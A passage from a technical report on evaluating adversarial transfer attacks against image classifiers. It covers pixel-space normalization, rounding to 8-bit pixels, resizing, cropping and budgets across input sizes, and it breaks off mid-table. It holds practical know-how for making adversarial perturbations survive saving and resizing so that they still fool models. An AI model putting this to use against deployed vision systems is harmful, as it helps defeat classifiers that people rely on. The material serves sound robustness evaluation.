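
### Keeping the attack in pixel space

The simplest remedy is to put normalization inside each model. If $x$ is an image with values from 0 to 1, the evaluator defines

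$$F_s(x) = f_s(N_s(x)), \qquad F_v(x) = f_v(N_v(x)),$$

and gives the attack only $F_s$. The constraints $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon/255$ and $0 \le x' \le 1$ then mean the same thing for every model, and the finished $x'$ goes to each victim without conversion. Gradients pass through $N_s$ automatically. For a Keras ResNet50V2, $N(x)$ is $2x - 1$. For a Keras ResNet50 it multiplies by 255, reverses the channels and subtracts the means, and for EfficientNet it only multiplies by 255.

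Adding normalization to a PyTorch model takes a few lines. The research code in *utils eval* defines a small normalization module and places it before the network, with constants for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Someone who copies the module for an ImageNet model has to replace the constants.

Foolbox, an attack library, does the same thing with a wrapper that takes the allowed pixel range and the preprocessing constants. Foolbox's *Examples* uses a range of 0 to 1 and gives the wrapper the ImageNet means and standard deviations. The library can also switch a wrapped model to another range and adjust the preprocessing to match. After a switch to 0 to 255, the budget should be in whole levels too. SecML, a security-testing library, also enforces its limits before normalization. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* explains this for a Euclidean budget of 5.

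For images that are already normalized, Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* instead requires the user to declare the means and standard deviations through a function called *set_normalization_used*. In an issue titled *set_normalization_used* on the project's tracker, talrub (2024) asked why the attack couldn't use the normalized handwritten digits that the model was trained on, since their pixels had started out between 0 and 1. A contributor replied that the attack algorithms work on that range, so the library first has to undo the normalization. Normalized digits fall outside it because subtracting the mean makes the black background negative. The question reflected a misunderstanding and not a bug, but a user who skips the declaration risks applying the wrong perturbation budget and clipping to the wrong range.

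The separate, similarly named library torchattack attaches each pretrained model's own preprocessing and normalization functions when it loads the model. This makes it harder to accidentally normalize a victim model's inputs with the surrogate's statistics.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark is built on the TransferAttack library. The evaluation settings they give for the library don't cover normalization, so anyone who adds a victim model should check how the code that loads it handles normalization.

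## Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Keeping an attack in pixel space gives the perturbation the right size, but most attacks still produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary 8-bit image can't store. Some formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store fractions. As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, point out, people seldom use them for machine learning. Saving a PNG therefore changes the adversarial image slightly even though PNG compression is lossless. (JPEG also rounds frequency coefficients, so whole-number pixels don't survive it unchanged.)

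### Three rounding rules

Software can remove a fraction by rounding to the nearest whole number, by truncating (dropping the fraction) or by rounding up. For a pixel whose clean level is 120, the saved level and the resulting change are:

| Perturbation | Value in the array | Nearest | Truncated | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 120.3 | 120 (0) | 120 (0) | 121 (+1) |
| -0.3 | 119.7 | 120 (0) | 119 (-1) | 120 (0) |
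| +7.65 | 127.65 | 128 (+8) | 127 (+7) | 128 (+8) |

Rounding to the nearest level erases both small perturbations. Truncating erases the positive one but turns the negative one from -0.3 into -1, more than three times the change the attack computed. Rounding up erases the negative one and turns the positive one into +1.

People often truncate without meaning to, because converting a NumPy array of floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers drops the fractions. This can change even a pixel value that should already be an integer. If floating-point error turns 128 into 127.99999, truncation saves it as 127.

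The last row of the table shows a budget violation. A budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 levels, so a pixel that uses all of it ends up 8 levels from the original after rounding, about 5% over the limit. Truncation keeps this pixel within the budget, but a pixel that moves down from 120 to 112.35 is truncated to 112, which is also a change of 8. The simplest fix is to lower the budget to 7 levels before the attack starts. The evaluator can also clip the saved pixels to the whole levels that the budget allows, here 113 to 127.

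A whole-number budget avoids the problem if the clean pixels are also whole numbers. Resizing can leave the clean image with fractional values, and the measured size of the perturbation then depends on whether the reference is the unrounded array or the rounded image. For example, adding 8 to a clean value of 120.6 gives 128.6, which rounds to 129. That is 8.4 levels above the original value but 8 above the rounded clean pixel, 121. Saving the clean image as 8-bit pixels and attacking the saved copy removes the ambiguity.

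### Which attacks stay on whole levels

Sign-gradient steps of 1 or 2 levels keep whole-number pixels whole, and so does clipping to a whole-number budget and to the range from 0 to 255. The three rounding rules then give the same result, apart from floating-point error, and saving the image as a PNG loses nothing.

After ten steps of 1.6 levels, by contrast, a pixel that hasn't reached the limits of the range has moved up or down by 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels. Only 0 and 16 are whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest level shifts the others by at most 0.4 levels and never returns a changed pixel to its clean value.

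Several common attack choices also produce pixel values that aren't whole 8-bit levels. PGD's random starting point usually has fractional pixel values. Attacks with a Euclidean budget scale the gradient instead of taking its sign, so pixels move by different amounts. Minimum-distortion attacks generally use an optimizer that treats pixel values as continuous.

### The discretization problem

Carlini and Wagner, who called this problem "discretization", also proposed a greedy repair in 2016. It rounds the image, then searches nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time until the network makes the intended mistake again.

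Bu and colleagues tested the repair on handwritten digits. With the default settings, 22.89% of the attacks succeeded after conversion to whole-number pixel values. The repair raised this to 99.67%, while the mean squared distortion rose by less than 1%. The repair needs many gradients from the attacked network. A transfer attacker has gradients from the surrogate, but restoring the surrogate's mistake doesn't guarantee that the victim will also make a mistake.

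Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to degrade adversarial examples only slightly. Bu and colleagues found much larger losses when they examined 35 methods for finding adversarial examples, including ten verification methods, which are meant to prove that a network has none. By their count, rounding could in theory affect 29 of the 35 (one passage in the journal version gives 28). Of these, 23 had no setting that would let users easily avoid the problem.

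They then ran 20 published tools and found that 14 lost successes when the images became whole-number pixels. Some of the results on ImageNet, with 100 images, were:

| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% | 23% |
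| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| ZOO | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 10% | 90% |

L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for small perturbations using the network's gradients. GenAttack, NES-PGD and ZOO work by querying the network.

Bu and colleagues call the last column the "gap". It is the share of a tool's successes that were lost, not the drop in percentage points, and it exceeds 50% for eight of the 20 tools. ZOO's success rate fell by 52 points, from 58% to 6%, so it lost about 90% of its successes. DeepXplore is also one of the eight. Its rate fell by 37 points, from 65% to 28%, so it lost more than half of its successes. One minus the gap is roughly what this report calls retention.

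In these tests the attack and the evaluation used the same network, so a difference between models can't explain the losses. But the tests measured white-box success, and a transfer rate need not fall by the same share, because a saved image can stop fooling the surrogate and still fool a victim model.

### Changing the attack settings

Bu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost successes by changing the tools' settings. This worked best for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Raising its confidence setting makes the optimizer continue after the network's prediction has changed, which leaves a safety margin. The success rate after conversion was 10% with confidence at 0, 99% at 15 and 100% at 30.

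The stronger images were still very close to the originals. If the reported squared errors use a pixel range of width 1, the root-mean-square change was about 0.31 levels at confidence 0, 0.62 at 15 and 0.91 at 30. Doubling the tiny change, by raising confidence from 0 to 15, was enough for nearly all the attacks to still work after rounding. Raising confidence did not help ZOO, which found no adversarial images at the higher settings. Moving DeepFool's images further past the decision boundary (where the network's predicted class changes) raised its success after conversion only from 23% to 24%.

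Whole-level steps raised NES-PGD's success rate but required many more queries. With a budget of 10 levels and steps of 1 level, 73% of its attacks succeeded after conversion, up from 53% with the default settings. The average number of queries rose from 12,470 to 214,552.

A setting in an attack library can also undo the advantage of whole-level steps. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM lost no successes to rounding in their original implementations, but both lost 90% of them in Foolbox with its binary search turned on, which was the default at the time. The search moves the finished adversarial image back towards the clean one until it lies close to the decision boundary, which produces fractional pixel values and removes the margin that protected the image against rounding. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "I-FGSM" alone whether the attack's images will still be adversarial after they are saved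 in 8-bit form.

Bu and colleagues avoid the rounding problem with an attack that uses only whole-number pixel values. It samples perturbations within the budget and queries the classifier to score them. It then compares the better perturbations with the worse ones to narrow the allowed range at randomly chosen pixels, and samples again. The attack needs no gradients and reached nearly 100% success, but it relies on class probabilities from the network it attacks, so in a strict transfer test it would have to run on the surrogate.

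### Choosing which way to round

Other researchers kept gradient-based attacks but changed how they produce whole-number pixel values. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) include whole-number pixel values in the definition of the attack problem, since an attacker wants to publish an image. Their attack first finds an adversarial image quickly, then moves along the decision boundary to reduce the distortion.

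Ordinary rounding would interfere with the second stage because it changes the length of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale each update until the rounded perturbation has the intended length. They report lower distortion after 20 iterations of their attack than after 100 iterations of DDN, an earlier attack that rounds after every iteration.

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) looked at 25 papers on adversarial examples from 2019 computer vision conferences. In 88% of them, the attacks produced arrays of real numbers that were not valid digital images. Bonnet et al. say that simply checking for fractional pixel values would defend against most of these attacks.

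They also explain when rounding shrinks a perturbation. Let $\rho$ be its Euclidean length in levels and $n$ the number of colour values. For a large perturbation, the rounding errors behave like independent noise spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, and the expected squared length after rounding is

$$\rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}.$$

Rounding makes a large perturbation slightly longer. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 5 on the 0-to-1 scale grows to about 5.02, which slightly exceeds a budget of 5.

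The formula fails for small perturbations because the rounding error then depends on the perturbation. If every value changes by less than half a level, the error cancels the perturbation exactly. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that rounding shortens perturbations in random directions when $\rho^2/n$ is below about 0.08, a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.28 levels. FGSM has a sharper threshold because it changes every value by the same amount. Rounding erases an FGSM perturbation smaller than half a level and enlarges one between 0.5 and 1 level to a full level.

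Their alternative uses the network's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. If $u_j$ is the fractional perturbation at value $j$, the saved perturbation $e_j$ must be one of the two neighbouring whole numbers. The method chooses among these to minimize

$$\sum_j e_j^2 + \lambda \sum_j g_j e_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of a loss that falls as the attack gets stronger, and $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength matters compared with distortion.

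For $u_j = 0.3$ the choices are 0 and 1. Choosing 1 adds one squared level of distortion, which is worthwhile only if $g_j$ is below $-1/\lambda$. The method ranks the values by their attack strength relative to the added distortion. It then searches for the smallest $\lambda$ that makes the image adversarial, testing candidates on the real network at most 18 times per image in the ImageNet experiments.

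With this rule, FGSM images for ResNet-18 needed no more distortion than the unrounded versions, and at some distortions they succeeded about 10 percentage points more often. The other attacks became slightly less effective. Ordinary rounding made all the attacks ineffective at these low distortions.

An adversarial image can fail after rounding even when its perturbation is large, if it lies close to the decision boundary. Bonnet and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, which required much larger perturbations. They show four of the worst cases, including three with root-mean-square changes of about 7 to 10 levels after ordinary rounding. Only one of the four, a picture of a zebra, still fooled the network as an ordinarily rounded PNG. Rounding added very little to perturbations of this size, but Bonnet and colleagues had searched for the lowest distortion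 that worked on each image, so the results probably lay just past the decision boundary. Because the four examples were chosen as some of the worst cases, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### What DMS measured

Zhu and colleagues propose DMS ("Do More Steps"), a method for saving adversarial images. Its first stage rounds each fractional pixel up if the gradient indicates that a higher value helps the attack, and down otherwise. Bu and colleagues had tried nearly the same idea, which raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's post-conversion success rate from 10% to 82%. If the image still fails, the second stage estimates which pixels matter most and raises the top 20% by one level. It then repeats the estimate and lowers the top 20% by one level.

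In the white-box tests, Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures. Success rates on ImageNet with Inception v3 were:

| Attack | Nearest | Truncated | Rounded up | DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 86.19% | 90.87% | 89.99% | 100.00% |
| MI-FGSM | 86.82% | 89.86% | 89.23% | 100.00% |
| PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 95.82% | 100.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 24.59% | 82.00% | 81.37% | 97.59% |

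In the Carlini-Wagner row, rounding to the nearest level lowers the attack's success rate by far the most, even though it alters each pixel the least. This is probably because truncation enlarges small perturbations. If a whole-number pixel moves by less than one level, truncation saves every upward change as 0 and every downward change as -1. This is the same as darkening the whole image by half a level and then moving each pixel half a level in the direction the attack chose. Rounding up does the same but brightens the image by half a level instead, which would explain why its success rate is so close to truncation's.

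A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the perturbation follows the gradient, its values have a bell-shaped distribution, and the root-mean-square change is 0.31 levels, as in Bu and colleagues' test at confidence 0. To first order, rounding to the nearest level then keeps about 70% of the perturbation's effect on the loss, while truncating or rounding up increases it to nearly 130%. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary needs almost all of its effect, so it usually fails after rounding to the nearest level but succeeds after truncating or rounding up. At 0.62 levels, rounding to the nearest level keeps about 100% of the effect, which fits the high survival rate at confidence 15.

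Bu and colleagues' 10% result for the same attack may not fit as well. They used the conversion supplied with each tool and describe rounding down as the default. If the Carlini-Wagner tool rounded down, the two papers' results for truncation differ sharply. If it rounded to the nearest level, 10% and 24.59% are at least broadly consistent. A paper that reports success "after saving" should therefore name the rounding rule.

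The I-FGSM row also differs from Bu and colleagues' result, in which I-FGSM lost no successes to rounding. Zhu and colleagues used a step of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 2.55 8-bit levels, so their pixel values didn't stay whole numbers. The table has no column for the unsaved images, so we can't tell how many successes were lost in saving. The first stage of DMS alone brought I-FGSM to 100%, so the images that had failed were presumably very close to succeeding.

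### The choice of rounding rule in transfer

Zhu and colleagues also tested the saved images on other models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, average success over eight victims was:

| Attack | Nearest | Truncated | Rounded up | DMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 5 steps | 25.36% | 24.96% | 24.90% | 25.39% |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 17.35% | 17.83% | 17.78% | 18.19% |
| I-FGSM, 15 steps | 13.45% | 14.65% | 14.73% | 14.85% |
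| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 35.44% | 35.25% | 35.14% | 35.83% |
| AdvGAN, 10 steps | 42.56% | 42.61% | 42.56% | 45.31% |

(AdvGAN trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.)

Transfer rates under the three ordinary rounding rules mostly differ by about a percentage point or less, far less than in the white-box Carlini-Wagner test. The differences are largest for 15-step I-FGSM and 15-step DI-FGSM, a variant that randomly resizes the image during the attack. In one such case, DI-FGSM with an Inception v4 surrogate fooled Inception-ResNet v2 on 36.6% of images after truncation and 32.6% after rounding to the nearest level.

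The same enlargement may explain why truncation sometimes does better here. If Zhu and colleagues divided a budget of 16 levels equally among 15 steps, each step was about 1.07 levels. A pixel that ended one step above or below its clean level would change by +1 or -1 after rounding to the nearest level, but by +1 or -2 after truncation. I-FGSM often reverses direction, so many pixels could end up only one step from their clean level. The 16-level budget is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues state only one maximum for these attacks, 0.3 without a unit, and give no separate budget for the transfer tests.

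Like the white-box tables, the transfer tables have no unrounded baseline, although the paper lists one among its comparison methods. They therefore compare the three rounding rules but don't measure how much transfer is lost by rounding. If the rules differ by a point, all three could still share a small loss.

DMS can't replace the missing baseline either, because it uses the surrogate's gradient again, which extends the attack slightly. Its 2.7-point lead for AdvGAN could come from the extra gradient information rather than from avoiding rounding damage.

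### Rounding at different budgets

For attacks that fill a budget of 8 or 16 levels, the case that rounding matters little rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose a sign-gradient attack starts from whole pixels and divides its budget into ten equal steps. A pixel that ends above its clean level can have moved by these amounts:

| Budget | Step | Possible upward changes | After rounding to the nearest |
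|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 levels | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 levels | 0.4 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| 8 levels | 0.8 | 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4, 8 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 |
| 16 levels | 1.6 | 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8, 16 | 3, 6, 10, 13, 16 |

Rounding shifts a pixel by at most 0.4 levels in every row. This alters each change by at most about 6% when the budget is 16, but when the budget is 1, it erases two of the five possible changes and enlarges two others. The loss could be substantial if the attack reverses the direction of change for many pixels, as I-FGSM often does.

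An attack with a small budget can avoid this loss. One-step FGSM with a budget of exactly 1 level produces whole-number pixel values, and Bonnet and colleagues found that it fooled ResNet-18 on almost every image. An iterative attack can also use steps of 1 level and clip to the budget, although with a budget of 1 each pixel then has only three possible values. An attacker who needs finer steps can use the surrogate's gradient to decide how to round the final image.

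Minimum-distortion attacks are much more vulnerable to rounding because they lack the margin that an attack normally gains by using its whole budget. Images from either kind of attack can still land close to the victim's decision boundary, which the attacker can't see, so rounding may correct a few of the victim's mistakes and cause a few new ones. Measuring the net effect requires a paired test of the same victim on the same images before and after rounding.

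## Resizing, cropping and models with different input sizes

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixel values, whereas rounding changes each value separately. An adversarial image with whole-number pixel values can be saved as a PNG without loss, but enlarging it by a single pixel can stop it from fooling even the network used to create it.

### Resampling as weighted averaging

A resized image has a new grid of pixels, most of which fall between the old ones. The software computes each new value as a weighted average of old values near the same place. For one row of the image, with old values $x_j$ and new values $y_i$,

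$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

It then does the same down the columns. Bilinear interpolation gives nearer pixels more weight and, when it enlarges an image, uses only the two nearest along each axis. Bicubic and Lanczos interpolation also use pixels from further away and give some pixels small negative weights. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one.

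The weights depend on the method and the two image sizes, but not on the picture. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) therefore writes resizing as a matrix that multiplies the image. It follows that

$$R(x + \delta) = R(x) + R(\delta),$$

so, apart from rounding and clipping, the victim receives the resized photograph plus the resized perturbation. We can work out what happens to the perturbation without knowing anything about the photograph.

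Suppose the attack raises and lowers alternate columns by $e$ levels, and the pipeline halves the width by averaging pairs of columns:

| Perturbation along a row | After averaging pairs |
|---|---|
| +e, -e, +e, -e | 0, 0 |
| +e, +e, -e, -e | +e, -e |
| +e, -e, -e, +e | 0, 0 |

The pattern that alternates at every pixel vanishes. The one that alternates every two pixels survives at full strength if the pairs line up with it, but vanishes when it is shifted by one column, as in the last row. Alignment hardly affects perturbations that stay the same over wide patches. This is why Jiang and Chen describe interpolation as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure.

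### Enlarging an image by one pixel

Going from 330 to 331 pixels sounds harmless. If we number the pixels from 0, the centre of new pixel $i$ lies at position $(i+0.5)\cdot\frac{330}{331}-0.5$ in the old image. That is slightly to the left of old pixel $i$, by

$$f = \frac{i+0.5}{331}.$$

This offset grows from almost 0 at the left edge to almost 1 at the right edge, so the sampling point drifts by nearly a whole pixel across the image. Bilinear interpolation computes $y_i = (1-f)\,x_i + f\,x_{i-1}$. For a perturbation that alternates between $+e$ and $-e$, the two neighbours have opposite signs, and the new value has size

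$$|1-2f|\,e.$$

The perturbation keeps its full strength at the left edge, falls to half strength a quarter of the way across, and vanishes in the middle. It then recovers towards the right edge, where it is shifted by one pixel. On average, half of it survives. A checkerboard alternates in both directions, so the horizontal and vertical factors multiply and only a quarter survives on average. A pattern that alternates every two pixels survives better. Even in the middle of the image, half of its columns keep their full value while the others go to zero.

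Ordinary pipelines have much the same effect. When PyTorch's ResNet-50 pipeline enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels, the sampling offsets repeat every eight new pixels. Those eight pixels keep 7/8, 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of an alternating pattern's amplitude, which again averages one half.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested the step from 330 to 331 pixels directly. (They were the team behind the second-placed defence in the NIPS 2017 contest.) They took 500 ImageNet images, enlarged them to 330 by 330 and attacked four networks at that size. Then they enlarged the adversarial images to 331 by 331 and classified them again. The surrogate and the victim had the same weights, so this is a same-weights control and the losses come from the pipeline alone. Two of the networks misclassified these shares, in percent:

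| Attack | Inception v3, 330 | Inception v3, 331 | ResNet-v2-101, 330 | ResNet-v2-101, 331 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 69.2 | 43.8 | 68.4 | 55.4 |
| FGSM, 5 levels | 68.8 | 51.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 63.6 | 49.0 | 76.2 | 67.4 |
| DeepFool | 97.4 | 0.6 | 99.0 | 1.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.4 | 2.2 | 99.0 | 5.2 |

The minimum-distortion attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, lost nearly all their effect because their examples barely cross the decision boundary. The error rate FGSM caused on Inception v3 fell by between 23% and 37%, with the largest drop at the smallest perturbation budget. On ResNet-v2-101 it fell by between 12% and 19%.

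Resizing also moves the picture by up to a pixel, so interpolation isn't the only possible cause. Xie and colleagues ran a second test that nearly isolates this movement. They placed the 330-pixel image in one corner of a 331-pixel frame, with a one-pixel strip of zeros along two sides. They computed the attack over three of the four corners and tested it in the fourth. The image's pixel values were unchanged, yet Inception v3's error rate fell from 99.1% to 2.8% on DeepFool images and from 99.2% to 29.8% on Carlini-Wagner images. With 2-level FGSM, the error rate barely changed, from 63.6% to 60.4%.

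A minimum-distortion attack can fail just because the image has moved. For FGSM, blurring seems to matter more than movement, though the comparison is imperfect. An attack computed over three positions should work better at a fourth than an attack computed at one size works at another.

The one-pixel resize reduced the attack's success about as much as the team's full defence of random resizing and padding. With that defence, Inception v3 misclassified 3.1% of Carlini-Wagner images and 2.7% of clean images. When the attacker instead made each image fool the network at 21 combinations of size and position, the error rate with the defence rose to 37.1%.

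Xie and colleagues write that the one-pixel resize destroys "transferability", by which they mean transfer between two input sizes of one network. A different victim network may respond differently to the same blurring. In TA-Bench, where the attack used 8 levels and the victims were different networks, official preprocessing removed only about an eighth of the errors.

### Cropping and borders instead of resizing

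An evaluator can avoid interpolation by not resizing images. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images on each of 18 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other 17, giving 306 pairs. The networks take different input sizes. The smallest MobileNet takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the large NASNet normally takes 331 by 331.

Su and colleagues report that resizing adversarial images can significantly reduce transfer, but they don't give a figure. They therefore cropped the image to its centre when the victim's input was smaller than the surrogate's, and added a white border when it was larger.

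| Surrogate's size | Victim's size | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 224 | The central 56% of the image |
| 224 | 299 | The whole image, with 44% of the input white |
| 331 | 128 | The central 15% of the image |
| 128 | 331 | The whole image, with 85% of the input white |

Cropping an image or adding a border to fit the victim model's input size leaves the remaining pixel values unchanged, so the perturbation is not blurred. Both methods introduce other biases. Cropping removes part of the perturbation, which lowers transfer, but it may also remove part of the object and cause mistakes unrelated to the attack. Adding a border keeps the whole perturbation, but the victim receives a small picture in a white frame, unlike anything in its training data, which should also cause mistakes unrelated to the attack.

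These ordinary mistakes count as successes in an untargeted test but mostly not in a targeted one, because a missing background or a white frame will rarely make the victim model predict the attacker's chosen class. Cropping and borders could therefore inflate the untargeted success rate and lower the matching targeted rate.

Cropping and padding also make a transfer test differ by direction. If network A takes larger images than network B, images made on A lose their edges when tested on B, while images made on B gain a frame when tested on A. Input size can't explain every asymmetry, though. In Su and colleagues' results, images made on VGG-16 fool Inception v2 far more often than the reverse, but both networks normally take 224 by 224 pixels.

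Another of their main findings is that adversarial images made on VGG networks transfer to all the other networks. White borders probably added some errors when the victim network took 299-pixel images. But images made on DenseNets, which also normally take 224-pixel images, would have had the same borders, and they transferred less well. So the VGG networks' advantage looks real, but the absolute transfer rates between networks with different input sizes are harder to trust.

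Su and colleagues don't describe testing clean images with the same crop or border, which would have shown how often the models misclassify them without an attack. Their I-FGSM budgets were 0.1 to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 26 to 77 levels, so their transfer rates aren't comparable with those measured at budgets of 8 or 16 levels.

The ordinary centre crop raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Resizing an image to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 discards about 23% of its area, along with any perturbation there. For an adversarial image of 224 by 224 pixels, this removes a border 14 pixels wide.

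How much cropping weakens the attack depends on the kind of budget. Under a maximum-change limit, changes to the border that is cropped away don't reduce the change allowed in the centre. If the attack spreads a Euclidean budget evenly over the image, the crop removes 23% of the perturbation's squared length and leaves it about 12% shorter. An attacker who knew about the crop would have used the whole budget in the centre.

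It is easy to crop an image twice by mistake. If an attacker prepares the clean image with the same official pipeline as the victim, the first crop removes 23% of the image and the victim's crop removes 23% of the rest, so the network receives only 59% of the original. Li and colleagues advise resizing to the surrogate's size without cropping, which avoids this.

### Budgets at different image sizes

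A Euclidean budget means different things at different sizes, because a larger image has more values to change. For a square colour image with sides of $s$ pixels, the root-mean-square change per value is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{3s^2}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{s\sqrt{3}}.$$

To keep this average constant, the budget has to grow in proportion to the image's side length. A Euclidean budget of 5 at 224 pixels corresponds to $5 \times 299/224 \approx 6.7$ at 299. Leaving it at 5 makes the average change 25% smaller on the larger image.

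Su and colleagues tried to correct for image size and probably overcorrected. According to their description, they divide the Euclidean distortion by the number of pixels, but dividing by the square root of that number would give the average change. Under their rule, a network that takes images 299 pixels wide appears 25% less robust than one that takes images 224 pixels wide, even if both need the same average change. For widths of 331 and 128 pixels, the difference is 61%. This could explain part of the apparent fragility of the large NASNet, the most accurate network in their study. It can't explain their whole finding that more accurate networks are easier to fool, because the maximum-change measure, which needs no correction for size, shows the same trend.

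*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that attacks on networks with higher-resolution inputs consistently needed smaller perturbations to achieve the same success, across several datasets, architectures and defences. It measures perturbations by mean squared error, which averages over the pixels, so two input sizes can differ in how hard they are to attack even when the average change per pixel is equal. A study that compares victim models at 224 and 299 pixels under the same perturbation budget therefore compares resolutions as well as architectures.

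Resizing a finished perturbation complicates things further, since its new length depends on its pattern. For bilinear enlargement from 224 to 299 pixels, the formulas above give:

| Perturbation with a length of 5 at 224 pixels | Approximate length at 299 pixels |
|---|---|
| Smooth over wide patches | 6.7 |
| Unrelated from pixel to pixel | 4.4 |
| Checkerboard | 2.2 |

Resizing doesn't always preserve maximum-change limits either, but bilinear interpolation does. Its weights are never negative, so no new value can change by more than the largest old change. Enlarging an image this way can weaken the perturbation but can't push it over the limit.

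Bicubic interpolation gives some pixels negative weights, so enlarging an image can push a perturbation past its original limit where the perturbation's signs match those of the weights. The possible increase depends on a free parameter, commonly set to -0.5 or -0.75. In the worst case, a perturbation limited to 8 levels reaches 12.5 levels after enlargement with the parameter at -0.5, and about 15 at -0.75. This requires a particular arrangement of signs over a block of 4 by 4 pixels, so only scattered pixels are likely to come near it.

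A perturbation can also meet a limit after the image is shrunk but exceed it in the original. If an attacker raises one column of pixels by 16 levels and leaves the next unchanged, averaging the two gives a change of 8. Researchers who report a limit should therefore give the image size at which they applied it.

### Choosing the size at which to attack

The attacker can work at the surrogate's input size, at the victim's, or at the size of the original photograph.

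Attacking at the surrogate's input size is the simplest option and requires no knowledge of the victim. The gradient is taken with respect to the same pixels the attacker changes. If the surrogate takes 224-pixel images and the victim takes 299-pixel images, the victim's pipeline enlarges the adversarial image, which blurs both the perturbation and the picture. This method suits tests of someone else's model, provided the report states that the transfer rate includes the effect of the enlargement.

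Generating adversarial images at the victim's input size can avoid the blurring from resizing. A convolutional surrogate can often run at that size. Otherwise, the attack resizes the image before the surrogate and passes the gradient back through the resize. Both methods require the attacker to know the victim's input size, and a test with victims of several sizes needs a separate set of adversarial images for each size. Differences between the victims' transfer rates then partly reflect differences between the attacks. Preprocessing can still change the pixels when the sizes match. For example, PyTorch's Inception v3 pipeline enlarges a 299-pixel image before cropping it back to 299.

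Attacking an image at its original size comes closest to what happens when someone uploads a picture. The attacker includes the resize in the surrogate, $F_s(x) = f_s(N_s(R_s(x)))$, and the budget applies to the image that people see and the website receives.

The perturbation then depends on the resize method. Suppose $R_s$ shrinks a photograph by a factor of 4 by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. All 16 pixels in a block receive the same gradient, so a sign-gradient attack changes them by the same amount. This produces a coarse pattern at the original size, which should largely survive if the victim shrinks the photograph by a factor of 3 instead. If $R_s$ reads only the middle 2 by 2 pixels of each block, as some bilinear implementations do, the other 12 receive no gradient and do not change. A victim that averages whole blocks would then reduce a change of 8 levels in the middle pixels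 to 2.

Wu, Gazo and colleagues won the targeted track of a contest at the IJCAI 2019 conference with the attack they describe in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019). The contest scored the average distance between clean and adversarial images at 299 by 299 pixels, while the victim models took various input sizes. They attacked at 299 because they would have had to resize images of any other size before the organizers measured them. They don't report how the same attack does at another size, so their result supports attacking at the size where the perturbation budget applies, but it doesn't show which size transfers best.

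### When libraries resize differently

Wu and colleagues also ran into a problem because two software libraries resized images differently. The organizers' example code used the bilinear method of PIL, a Python imaging library now maintained as Pillow. The team's attack ran in TensorFlow, and bilinear resizing in TensorFlow versions up to 1.13 gave different results from PIL's.

This lowered the team's success rate when the attack stopped early, as soon as the image fooled all the surrogates. Presumably some images fooled them after TensorFlow's resize but not after PIL's. Wu and colleagues don't say how many successes the team lost this way. To address this, they rounded the image at every step, resized it with PIL and checked the result, so that the attack stopped only when the image the organizers would test was adversarial.

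Libraries' results differ most when they shrink images. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) trace this to aliasing, where software skips pixels and fine detail appears in the small image as a false pattern. To prevent this, software should average over a wider area the more it shrinks the image. They found that PIL widened its filter in this way, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow kept theirs at a fixed width by default.

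When an image shrinks by half, a fixed bilinear filter averages two pixels with weights of 1/2 and 1/2. A widened one uses four, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. (*What it Thinks is Important is Important* equates averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels with bilinear resizing, which is right for the fixed filter and wrong for PIL's.) The effect on a perturbation can be large:

| Shrinking step | Pattern along the row | Fixed filter keeps | Widened filter keeps |
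|---|---|---|---|
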